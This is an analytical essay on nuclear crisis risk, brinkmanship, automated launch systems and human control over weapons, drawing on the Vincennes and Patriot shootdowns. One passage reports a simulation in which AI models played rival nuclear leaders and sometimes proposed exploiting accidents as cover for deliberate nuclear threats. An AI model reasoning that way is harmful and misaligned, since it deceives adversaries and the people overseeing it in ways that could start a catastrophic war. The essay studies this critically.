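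Hellman accepts that engineers' methods for nuclear power plants do not transfer directly to deterrence. A cooling pump either works or has failed, whereas crises vary in severity. But he is right that a rough estimate of the risk can still matter. Even a risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to almost 10 per cent over a century. A reform that carries its own dangers might be foolish if the present risk is 0.0001 per cent a year and wise if it is 1 per cent.

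### Control, luck and overconfidence

Near misses can end safely through control or through luck. A safe outcome is due to control if measures that people deliberately set up would probably have produced it again in slightly different circumstances, and due to luck if it depended on something nobody had arranged. NORAD's check of the sensors in 1979 is an example of control, while Vasili Arkhipov's presence on B-59 was luck, at least as an explanation of why the submarine's torpedo was not fired.

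Kennedy's response to the loss of the U-2 over Cuba is harder to classify. According to Hellman, the president and his advisers had agreed four days earlier to attack any missile site that shot one down. After the U-2 was shot down, Kennedy had second thoughts, which infuriated the military. He had control in the sense that the person in charge decided what happened. But he departed from the agreed plan, and another president might have followed it.

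Officials who mistake luck for control may take more risks in the next crisis. Pelopidas (2017) argues in *The unbearable lightness of luck* that overconfidence in our ability to control nuclear weapons is itself a danger. He traces it to three failures to learn from past crises and finds that some of its sources are especially acute in France. He also notes that the last senior witness of the Cuban crisis has died, so leaders can no longer ask one how close to nuclear war it felt.

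Even Kennedy's advisers disagreed about the risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. Hellman quotes Douglas Dillon as saying that they "didn't think there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange". McGeorge Bundy put the risk at one in 100, while McNamara remembered thinking he might not live out the week. None of them knew at the time about the nuclear torpedoes or the short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba, so any estimate they made then left out some of the worst dangers.

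Psychology gives another reason to expect overconfidence. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* (McDermott 2026) lists the illusion of validity among leaders' biases. This is undue trust in a judgement because the information behind it seems to fit together. A leader who has come through several crises safely has a very coherent story about his own skill. McDermott argues that such biases have more influence in many of the new nuclear powers, where one person dominates the regime and institutions do little to restrain him. These are good reasons to distrust officials' confidence, but they do not show how much luck contributed to any particular escape.

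### Whether wars begin by accident

Other scholars doubt that accidents start wars at all. Quackenbush (2023), in *The problem with accidental war*, observes that many theories of conflict assume a crisis can spiral into a war that nobody decided to fight. The First World War is the usual example, but he says modern research suggests that it resulted from deliberate choices. CNAS (2024), a Washington research institute, likewise argues in a commentary that history provides few examples of wars that policymakers had not authorised, and that rivals often find ways to step back. It cites Kennedy's restraint after the U-2 was shot down.

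Pottinger and Turpin (2024), former American officials, apply the argument to China. They think reducing the risk of military accidents is reasonable but say a mishap is only a possible pretext for war. They rely on the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who examined the origins of nearly every war over several centuries and criticised scholars who call wars accidental.

This history is good evidence that a collision at sea or a stray aircraft will not by itself start a war between two governments that don't want one. It is much weaker evidence about launching on a false alarm, because such a launch would also be a deliberate choice, though one based on a false belief. Governments in the older wars also had days or weeks to discover an error, but a leader who must launch before warheads arrive has minutes, and no past war tested decisions made under that limit.

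### Records that could narrow the range

Opening the archives could settle some of the most important disputes. The General Staff's records might show whether anyone above the warning centres believed the alarms of 1983 and 1995. A log or an honest report from B-59 might show whether the crew began to prepare its nuclear torpedo. If the files showed that senior officers routinely rejected such alarms because of separate evidence, pessimists would have to concede that more safeguards remained than they thought. Evidence that a leader had begun to prepare a launch would greatly weaken the optimists' case.

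Routine figures would help even more, because they show how well each stage stops errors. The American figures that Barrett and colleagues used include 999 alarms over a possible threat and six threat assessment conferences in seven years, or about one conference for every 167 alarms. If the next stage stopped errors equally well, a false alarm would bring the president into a missile attack conference only about once in two centuries, which is consistent with the fact that none ever has. Optimists could fairly cite that figure for quiet times. But the next stage may work less well, particularly in a crisis, and NORAD has not released its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s.

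A standard incident report could record what caused each alarm, how far up the chain it went, how long officers took to resolve it and which checks remained. It would also need to record whether those checks shared a computer, a data link or an assumption with the one that had failed. To avoid revealing military weaknesses to enemies, governments could give the full reports to cleared outside investigators and publish only yearly counts for each stage. Separate counts for quiet periods and crises would be especially useful, since the two sides disagree most about how many safeguards survive a crisis.

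## Threats that depend on losing control

A crisis that weakens the safeguards endangers both sides. Some strategists have argued that a government can use that shared danger to get its way, so on their theory a slight loss of control can be useful.

### A threat nobody would choose to carry out

Suppose two states could each destroy the other even after being attacked, and one threatens nuclear war unless the other gives up some territory. The threatened state can reasonably answer that the threat is not credible, because no sane leader would choose to be destroyed for territory. A promise to defend an ally has the same weakness. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, doubted that the United States would "trade New York for Paris".

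The American economist Thomas Schelling (1980) gave the best-known account of threats that depend on losing control in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He called this the "threat that leaves something to chance". The leader takes steps that might cause a war through a false alarm, a panicking officer or a misunderstanding, rather than threatening to start one deliberately, and he cannot fully control whether war follows. The opponent therefore has good reason to be afraid, even if he is certain that the leader would never start a nuclear war on purpose.

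Schelling pictured two people roped together on a curved slope that gets steeper towards a cliff edge. Neither can frighten the other by threatening to jump, but one of them can start to walk down the slope. He may slip despite his best efforts and drag the other with him, and neither knows exactly how slippery the ground is. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling described nuclear crises as a "competition in risk taking", a phrase that Schwartz and Horowitz quote in *Out of the Loop* (2025).

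To create such a risk, a government has to do something that makes events harder to manage, such as sending an armoured column towards a blockaded Berlin. Announcing the risk is not enough. Schelling thought the American landing in Lebanon in 1958 succeeded because it was risky.

His purest example is an imaginary black box containing a roulette wheel. The wheel spins once a day, and on an unlucky number the box sets off a general war. Its owner shows the opponent that nobody can stop the box until the opponent complies. The daily risk has to be small because the danger begins as soon as the box is switched on and the opponent needs time to give in.

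### How much risk is worth running

The political scientist Robert Powell developed formal models of such contests in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* (1990). A simple bargaining condition lies behind them. Count yielding as zero, let prevailing be worth *S* more than yielding, and let disaster cost *D* more than yielding. If standing firm carries a risk *r* of disaster and otherwise succeeds, it is worthwhile only if

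(1 − *r*)*S* − *rD* ≥ 0, or *r* ≤ *S*/(*S* + *D*)

If *S* is 1 and *D* is 99, a side should accept at most a 1 per cent risk. A side that cares more about the prize, or fears the disaster less, can accept more risk, which gives it an advantage. If both limits were known, the side with the lower limit would have little reason to start. In practice, each side has to guess the other's limit, and both may keep hoping that the other will reach its limit first.

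The limit is lower if the opponent might not yield. Suppose the opponent yields with probability *q*, and the leader backs down if the opponent does not. The limit becomes *qS*/(*qS* + *D*), which is about 0.25 per cent if *q* is one in four.

Accidents make the calculation worse. If a leader means to run a 1 per cent risk of disaster and accidents add an independent 2 per cent risk, the total is 1 − (0.99 × 0.98), or 2.98 per cent, almost three times what the leader meant to accept. That risk would be worth taking only if disaster were no more than about 33 times as bad as winning would be good.

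The gap grows as the crisis continues. The next table applies these figures to each week, following Schelling's example of a 1 per cent weekly risk.

| Length of crisis (illustrative figures) | Risk the leader intended | Risk with accidents included |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1% | 3% |
| 4 weeks | 4% | 11% |
| 12 weeks | 11% | 30% |
| 26 weeks | 23% | 54% |

A leader who has come through several weeks unharmed may conclude that the danger was never great. Schelling compared this to surviving one round of Russian roulette and deciding that the game is safe.

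A leader who notices the extra 2 per cent risk should yield if yielding would end it. But if accidents are just as likely whatever he does, they shouldn't affect his choice, and standing firm at 1 per cent breaks even again. The risk of accidents therefore gives a leader reason to yield only to the extent that yielding reduces it. The danger of early delegation that Arceneaux describes is a reason to doubt that yielding would reduce the risk, since a crisis is harder to calm once more officers can fire.

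Neither side can tell which part of the risk the other intended. A stray aircraft may look like a deliberate provocation, and the pilot's government may be tempted to let the rival keep thinking so. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, built this ambiguity into simulated crises. Three AI models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 matches. The simulation occasionally replaced a player's chosen move with a more aggressive one, and only that player learned that it was an accident.

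Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the matches. In some, the models' written reasoning included proposals to exploit the accident, for example as cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. Frightening the rival seldom worked, since opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions. No human leader took part and no lives were at stake, so this figure is a poor guide to what a government would do. The matches do show how easily an accident can become part of a bluff when the other side cannot tell that it was an accident.

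### Whether leaders gamble this way

Schwartz and Horowitz object that leaders cannot really leave nuclear war to chance, because somebody still has to decide to launch. Leaders can raise the risk in several ways, such as making public threats, keeping forces on high alert and giving launch authority to junior officers. Short of a mechanical failure, all of these leave the final choice to a person, who may refuse to launch.

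Schelling wrote that even an orderly government is an imperfect system for making decisions, especially in a crisis. Its choice may depend on who is in the room, which studies are finished and how an officer with delegated authority interprets his instructions. A series of such choices could lead a government into war without anyone having planned it.

This answer works only if wars can plausibly start that way. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5*, a discussion of the historian Marc Trachtenberg's work, observes that Schelling's strategy assumes a strong possibility of inadvertent war. Quackenbush and others who doubt that wars begin by accident therefore have reason to doubt the strategy. But an opponent who wrongly believes that events could escape control may still give way, so the strategy could succeed even if these skeptics are right.

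The Cuban missile crisis is the usual test case. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) model it as brinkmanship and, judging by their numbers, it came very close to the brink. But much of what American leaders did looks like the opposite of Schelling's advice to frighten an opponent with the chance of losing control. They tried hard to prevent an accidental clash, as when McNamara stopped the polar U-2 flights.

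A defender of the theory can point out that the same leaders announced a naval quarantine and put their bombers on high alert, both of which made war more likely. Schelling wanted the risk to stay moderate. Kennedy may have raised the danger in one large step and then tried to keep it from rising further, which would fit the theory fairly well.

The odds of war that Kennedy reportedly gave, between one in three and even, fit the bargaining condition less well. Under that condition, a leader who knowingly accepts a one-in-three risk must think disaster is at most twice as bad as prevailing is good, and one who accepts even odds must think it is no worse than prevailing is good. That is hard to believe of a nuclear war. Kennedy may have been thinking of a smaller war, or speaking loosely afterwards. Otherwise, he had let the risk rise far above any level he would have chosen.

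A hidden risk increases the chance of disaster without putting any pressure on the opponent. In 1962, the Americans did not know that the Soviet submarines carried nuclear torpedoes, so the torpedoes could not have made Kennedy more cautious.

Scholars disagree about whether nuclear threats have worked more generally. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a study by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for anything beyond self-defence. In one of their cases, the Kargil War of 1999, Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir and hoped that its arsenal would make India accept the result, but India did not. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues that nuclear threats can work and that states with larger arsenals can run greater risks. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* raises the more basic objection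 that such threats leave the catastrophe itself to chance. Even if a government had won nine such contests, its policy would have failed if it lost the tenth.

### Handing the threat to a machine

Schelling suggested in a footnote that his roulette box might be safer because its owner can't change his mind. The more automatic the mechanism, the less an opponent gains by holding out to test the owner's nerve, so the dangerous period should be shorter. *Arms and Influence* describes a similar idea in the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws out his steering wheel, he can no longer swerve, so the other must swerve to avoid a crash.

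Payne's earlier essay *AI Arms and Influence*, which has the same title as his paper on simulated crises, distinguishes a leader on the slippery slope from a driver without a steering wheel. The leader still has some control and leaves the rest to chance, while the driver is certain to crash unless the other driver turns away.

Schwartz and Horowitz apply the steering-wheel argument to nuclear weapons. A computer programmed to launch when an opponent crosses a line will do so even if launching is suicidal for its owner. Handing the decision to a computer might therefore make an opponent believe a threat it would otherwise doubt, including one made to protect a conquest.

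They tested the idea with surveys in Britain. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, after which President Putin threatened a nuclear strike if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically.

| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 members of Parliament, 2024 |
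|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seemed more likely if NATO crossed the line | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No clear difference |
| Less support for crossing the line | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, by 9 points |
| Accidental nuclear use seemed more likely | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No clear difference |

Automation made the politicians more willing to back down, although they did not find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or that an unprecedented machine may have given them a better excuse to retreat. The effects are modest, and a person answering a questionnaire has none of the information or pressure that a cabinet would have.

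The surveys also avoided the hardest practical problem, proving that the system is switched on, by telling respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed it. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that a real government would struggle to prove this. It would not show an enemy the program, for fear of revealing a weakness. If automation brought an advantage, the government would also have a reason to claim a system it had never built. They reply that an opponent who thinks the claim might be true may still be cautious. That is reasonable, but an opponent who wrongly guesses that the claim is a bluff would press ahead and trigger the system.

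False triggers are a more serious objection. Suppose a machine launches whenever one sensor reports an attack, and the sensor gives a false report in one hour out of 10,000. Over a 30-day crisis, the chance of a mistaken launch is about 7 per cent, far above the 1 per cent limit in the earlier example. Requiring a matching report from a second, independent sensor would cut the chance to less than 0.001 per cent. But if the second sensor repeated one in ten of the first one's false reports, the chance would be 0.7 per cent, and sensor errors alone would account for most of the limit.

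Software also fails in circumstances its designers did not think of. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) gives the example of eight F-22 fighters that lost their navigation and some of their communications when they crossed the international date line in 2007. Programs that follow fixed rules work well in predictable settings but often badly in new ones, and designers have no data from a real nuclear war to test a launch system against.

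An enemy or a third party might also interfere with the machine. The wargame evidence that Schwartz and Horowitz cite is about this danger, not about players who chose automation. Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran crisis games with military officers, officials and academics, and gave some groups a way to hack the opponent's nuclear command system, which many used. In one scenario, 11 to 21 per cent of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. A state that automated its arsenal to look more resolute could therefore tempt a rival to disable the system and strike first.

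The last objection is that a machine cannot call off a planned strike, as Kennedy did after a U-2 was shot down over Cuba. A computer programmed with the plan he had agreed to beforehand would have bombed the missile site. The officers who shot down the plane were already disobeying a standing order. This weakens an argument that supporters of automation might make, that Moscow would have controlled its officers more tightly if it had known that retaliation was certain.

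An override would let a leader cancel a mistaken launch, but it would also weaken the threat, because an opponent who knew about it could hope that the leader would use it. If the leader hid the override, he would be relying on a bluff, and if he left it out, a single false trigger could start a war. Two opponents with automated systems would be even worse off, since each would have given up its own ability to back down on the assumption that the other still could.

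Horowitz and colleagues expect automation to be most tempting for states that fear losing their weapons or leaders in a first strike. A regime that distrusts its generals might also automate so that a few loyal people could run the whole arsenal. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have proposed an automated system for the United States because new weapons such as hypersonic missiles leave less time to respond. They want to guarantee retaliation, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter, which still relied on an officer to send the order. Better-protected missiles and communications would serve the same purpose without letting a faulty sensor start a war, and Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that nuclear states invest in them.

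## When a human operator counts as being in control

The officer who would have sent the Soviet launch order through Perimeter would not necessarily have been in control. He might have known only what the system reported, had no time to question it, or seen no real alternative to agreeing. Crews of automated conventional weapons face the same problem, and official investigators have reconstructed several cases in which they shot down the wrong aircraft.

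### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers picture an automated process as a loop in which a machine senses something, decides what to do and acts. They describe a person's role by where that person fits in the loop. The definitions below come from *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016).

| Place | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each action | The machine waits |
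| On the loop | Watches and can stop the machine | The machine carries on |
| Out of the loop | Starts the machine but cannot supervise it or step in | The machine carries on until it finishes |

Strategic Air Command's "go" order for its bombers kept a person in the loop, while Winnefeld's delayed strike would put the president on the loop.

These terms leave out how well the person can do the job. In Scharre's account, effective control requires operators to be able to predict how a machine will behave where they are using it, including when it will fail, and to correct it when it goes wrong. If a faulty weapon attacks something every ten seconds and its supervisor needs a minute to notice the fault, understand it and press the stop button, about six attacks will go ahead, although the supervisor is on the loop throughout. Scharre says that a steering wheel in a self-driving car gives an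 inattentive passenger in fast, dense traffic only "the illusion of control". An attentive person at low speed could use the same wheel to prevent a crash.

### Why supervising a machine is hard

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate a process because they consider people slow and unreliable, but they leave people the tasks that nobody has worked out how to automate. These tasks are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

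Even a motivated person struggles to pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Operators who rarely run the process by hand also lose the skill to do it, yet they have to take over just when conditions are abnormal. Asking a person to check a computer's decisions is also contradictory when his employer installed the computer because it makes them better than he does. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators get the least practice.

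The loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which Scharre discusses, illustrates the problem of taking over from automation. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disengaged, leaving the pilots to fly the aircraft. Within 11 seconds they worked out that they had lost the airspeed readings. The aircraft was still flying normally, but they misread what it did next and stalled it, killing all 228 people aboard.

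A related danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Even a diligent operator may think it a waste of time to check a system that has been right a thousand times, and in combat the delay may be fatal. The operator of a mature system also has less reason to doubt it than Stanislav Petrov had to doubt his new satellites.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled Airbus flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship had the Aegis combat system, which tracks many targets by radar and displays them to the crew. The main source is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led.

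The ship's recorded data showed an aircraft climbing steadily inside a commercial air corridor and sending a civilian identification code, but the crew believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them. Aegis was not designed to identify types of aircraft, so people had to make that judgement.

The crew had some reason for suspicion. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, which was also a civilian airport, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. Early in the flight, an operator's equipment briefly picked up a military code that the crew associated with F-14s. The code may have come from another aircraft on the ground, because the operator had to move the area he was interrogating by hand to follow the target. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial airliner, but nobody else in the control room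 challenged the identification.

The crew member who coordinated the air picture then reported that the aircraft was losing height, although his own console would have shown it gaining height. Medical experts the investigators consulted suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person convinced of one story unconsciously rejects information that does not fit. The officer advising the captain on air threats had the same information on his console but did not check it. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The large screens the captain used could not show altitude.

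The decision to fire came seven minutes and five seconds after the radar first detected the aircraft. Captain Will Rogers knew of a possible threat for about four of those minutes. He had permission to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but waited because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. When it came within ten miles, he had less than a minute left. He turned the firing key believing that the aircraft was an F-14, was descending and had ignored repeated warnings.

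Two senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have determined the decision, because an aircraft at that height and distance could still have attacked. If Crist was right, checking the correct console might have saved the airliner. Crowe's view is more troubling for anyone who relies on a person in the loop, because it implies that hardly anything the captain could have learned in the last minute would have changed his decision.

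The mistaken account also reached the public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe at first announced that the plane had been diving outside its normal corridor at more than 500 miles an hour. Fogarty found that it had been climbing inside the corridor at 400 to 475 miles an hour.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Vincennes crew misread or ignored correct data, but in 2003 operators of the Patriot, an American air defence system, believed their system when it was wrong. In the Patriot's semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, who worked on such systems as a psychologist for the US Army for some 35 years, describes both modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). The army originally told crews not to use automatic mode because the software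 handled ambiguous cases badly, but it came to rely on that mode after the Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991.

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to Scharre, an operator had to approve the shot and did. Both crew members died.

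The operators had about one minute to decide. According to the British Ministry of Defence, Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the operators had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The software's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were also too loose for the threat from Iraq. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the accident was partly caused by a failure of the Tornado's "identification friend or foe" equipment, which should have marked it as friendly.

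Scharre counts the computer's classification, the identification equipment and the human operator as three independent safeguards that all failed. But the operator was hardly independent, because he had been trained to adopt the computer's conclusion, and a person who nearly always agrees with a machine adds little protection against its mistakes.

Commanders responded by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone brought a launcher to "ready". On 2 April radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only meant to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker looked for a target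 near the false track and probably found a US Navy F/A-18. The jet's pilot, Nathan White, was killed.

In this case a person took the step that released the missile but did not intend to fire it. The Patriot's "ready" order combined preparation with permission to fire, which the Soviet nuclear procedure kept separate.

Few of the aircraft that the Patriots might have fired at were enemies. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, compared nine engagements of enemy missiles with some 41,000 coalition flights. The Patriots wrongly fired at two of those flights, or about one in 20,500, but these mistakes made up 18 per cent of the system's 11 engagements. Even if a crew correctly believed that the system rarely misidentified aircraft, they could therefore be wrong to trust a particular warning.

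The Board recommended giving operators more control. But it judged that all nine engagements of enemy missiles had succeeded or probably succeeded, and a slower procedure might have let some through. Hawley doubts that more human involvement would help without much better preparation. He writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. The army has since taught crews to question the system's identifications, but he thinks their training is still too short. He is no longer sure what adequate training for this job would be.

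The problem goes beyond these two American systems. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, also examines the shooting down of airliners over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020.

### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest operator takes the blame and protects the reputation of the machine and the organisation behind it.

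Her idea fits the second Patriot case well. An army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because he did not abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the army trained them to do. British findings on the Tornado appear to conflict. The Register (2004) quotes a reference to "inexperienced US troops, heavily reliant on technology", but the Ministry of Defence's accident summary describes the crew as fully trained. Both may be accurate if the army had trained them for a different kind of battle, in which case blaming inexperience alone would overlook the army's decision to train them that way.

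The Vincennes case fits less well. The defence secretary told Crist to withdraw an administrative censure, according to a memorandum in the US Department of Defense's file. Crowe held Iran principally responsible, and no operator served as a scapegoat for Aegis, which had worked as designed.

Elish's idea also does not excuse every operator. It is fair to ask whether a competent person with the same information and time would have acted differently. The adviser on the Vincennes could have checked the altitude in a second or two, but the Patriot officer needed to know or remember which mode his batteries were in and what that meant.

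### How one fault can spread through a force

Scharre argues against taking people out of the loop mainly because of how far a mistake can spread before anyone stops it. He compares four ways to attack an enemy's radars, all of which might use the same sensor and software.

| Weapon | Who chooses the target | What a targeting fault could do |
|---|---|---|
| HARM, a missile that flies for about four and a half minutes | A person, before launch | Hit one wrong target near the intended one |
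| Harpy, a munition that can search for more than two and a half hours | The weapon | Hit one wrong target anywhere in a wide area |
| Drone that asks for approval (hypothetical) | A person, for each attack | Hit one wrong target before the person stops further attacks |
| Drone that does not ask (hypothetical) | The drone | Hit wrong targets until it runs out of missiles |

The danger is greater across a whole force because identical weapons share the same flaws, whereas Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of people would make exactly the same mistake at once.

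Suppose 100 crews each have a 1 per cent chance of attacking a wrong target on a given day, independently of one another. They will make one mistake a day on average, and the chance of ten or more on the same day is less than one in ten million. Suppose instead that there are 100 autonomous drones, each carrying four missiles, and that on one day in 1,000 a shared fault makes every drone fire all its missiles at wrong targets. The drones average 0.4 mistakes a day, fewer than the crews, but all 400 happen on the same day. A general who cares about the average might prefer the drones, but one who fears starting a war by accident should probably prefer the crews.

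The Patriot record weakens Scharre's assumption that people err independently. If an army trains all its operators to trust the same software, they may all approve the same wrong target. Suppose the drones have to ask for approval and each of the 100 operators has a 90 per cent chance of accepting the first false target. About 90 wrong attacks would follow, which is still far fewer than 400, provided the operators see the result and refuse the next request. Most of the benefit of human approval in this example comes from the operators' ability to stop after the first mistake.

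To stop a system, operators must also understand what went wrong. Commanders added a safeguard in the ten days between the Patriot shootdowns, but an officer misunderstood it and released the second missile.

### Tracking and tracing

"Meaningful human control" is a standard under which a person must understand a system and be able to direct it, not just approve its output. The British organisation Article 36 brought the phrase into diplomacy in 2013. It became popular partly because governments could support it without agreeing on what it required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to make it precise by proposing two conditions.

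The tracking condition requires the system, including its people and procedures as well as the machine, to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If the people responsible have a strong reason not to attack airliners, the system's behaviour must change when the target is an airliner. The Vincennes and its crew failed the condition because the airliner's civilian code and its climb did not affect the decision to fire.

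Under the tracing condition, at least one person in the chain of design and use must understand what the system can do and recognise that others may justly hold them responsible for its effects. The second Patriot shootdown seems to fail this condition when the order was given. The order came from an officer who did not have its consequences in mind, rather than from the people who understood the automatic mode.

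Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack. A well-designed weapon could in principle meet both with nobody watching, if its commander understood its limits. Campaigners who want a person to authorise every use of force consider this too weak. The Vincennes case partly supports the philosophers, since the captain turned the key himself and still did not provide meaningful control. But Scharre's argument counts against them, because a person who can stop a faulty weapon is useful even if nobody foresaw the fault.

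Another objection to the tracking condition is that relevant reasons can conflict. A captain has a reason to protect his ship and a reason to spare strangers, and the condition does not by itself rank them. The condition is also hard to test, because a system may respond properly in every trial and then fail in circumstances that nobody thought to try, as the Patriot's classification software did over Kuwait.

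Critics might add that the tracing condition would only select the next person for Elish's crumple zone. The condition gives some protection against this, because a person who could not have understood the system does not satisfy it. However, the philosophers also accept someone who was merely in a position to understand it. Almost any officer with access to a manual could meet that standard, so the condition must also require that he had the training and time to learn what the manual explained.

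### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The United States avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". Since 2012, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 (revised in 2023) has required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It does not ban them, but it requires testing and training, and senior officials must review many of these weapons before development and again before use. Scharre notes that the directive's purpose is to make unintended engagements less likely and less harmful.

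In a paper for the Geneva talks in 2018, the US government said that "appropriate" is a flexible term. The right level of judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of combat and functions within a weapon. People may exercise that judgement by deciding where, when and why to use the weapon, without controlling each shot by hand.

This position is closer to the philosophers' account than the wording suggests, since neither requires a person at the trigger. The American approach also has a practical advantage, because a ship under attack by many fast missiles may have no time for individual approvals, and requiring them could lose the ship without protecting anyone. Its weakness is that "appropriate" sets no minimum. An official could decide that a minute is enough time for a Patriot crew without showing what the crew can check in that time.

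American air defences have long had to operate under "positive human control", a different requirement from positive control of nuclear forces. Hawley writes from experience that nobody ever clearly defined the requirement and that it had little effect. Officials considered it met even when there was little more than "a warm body" at the controls. A better rule would state what the operator must be able to find out, how long he has and what he can stop.

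### AI and the nuclear decision

In Lima on 16 November 2024, the American president Joe Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first such statement by the two countries' leaders. They did not define control, set up inspections or limit the use of AI in the work leading up to a decision.

AI is most likely to be used in that preparatory work. It could sort satellite and radar signals, watch for unusual movements of mobile missiles, or help staff compare strike plans. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI could give commanders information faster but that a human must always make the decision. Conventional forces already use AI heavily. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes how American and Israeli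 forces used AI in the 2026 war with Iran to follow hundreds of thousands of moving objects and select targets. American forces struck more than 10,000 of those targets in four weeks.

The same essay makes the best case that AI will stay out of launch decisions. AI, like any automated launch system, would lack data from a nuclear war and be exposed to enemy interference. Nuclear targets are also mostly large and chosen in advance, so armed forces need little help finding them. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. Above all, leaders do not like to give up power. A democratic leader who proposed handing over the decision would face an outcry, and an authoritarian one would be even less willing to share it. On this view, Biden and Xi agreed easily because neither had considered doing otherwise.

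These are good reasons to think that no government will soon give a computer formal authority to launch, although they are weaker for a regime that expects to lose its leaders in a first strike and might automate retaliation. AI Frontiers also argues that no leader would blindly follow an AI's advice against his own judgement. That is probably true, but automation bias shapes that judgement before he decides. Rogers fired on his own judgement of an aircraft whose altitude his staff had reported wrongly, and a president would depend even more on what others told him.

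AI might also make separate warnings less independent. If one model processes both the satellite and the radar data, a flaw in the model could make both appear to confirm an attack.

AI Frontiers predicts that AI will also shorten the time leaders have to decide. They have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning and choose a response. Hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI-assisted guidance to manoeuvre around sensors, could cut this to less than ten. An AI system that analyses warnings faster might restore a few of those minutes, but only if leaders use them to check the warning rather than to decide sooner.

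### Making human control checkable

Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. The shootdowns suggest some of these safeguards. Officers could have access to sensor data that the AI has not processed, and procedures could set a minimum time for checking it. The Patriot's "ready" order fired a weapon, and no preparatory step should be able to do that.

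Exercises could measure whether operators actually check the warnings they receive. Examiners would insert false warnings without telling the crew and count how many the crew rejected. A few successes would prove little, because a crew that accepts one false warning in ten as genuine still has about a 35 per cent chance of getting through ten tests without an error. The crew would have to reject 29 false warnings in a row for examiners to rule out an error rate that high with 95 per cent confidence. Examiners would also have to include realistic simulations of genuine warnings, or crews could pass by rejecting everything.

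A government could run such tests on its own forces, but could not easily prove the results to a rival. Proving that an automated launch system is switched off, or does not exist, is at least as hard as proving that one is switched on, because inspectors would have to search software and communications that the state wants to hide. Rivals could start by exchanging descriptions of which steps require a person, though each would have to trust the other's description.

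### The Geneva conference of November 2026

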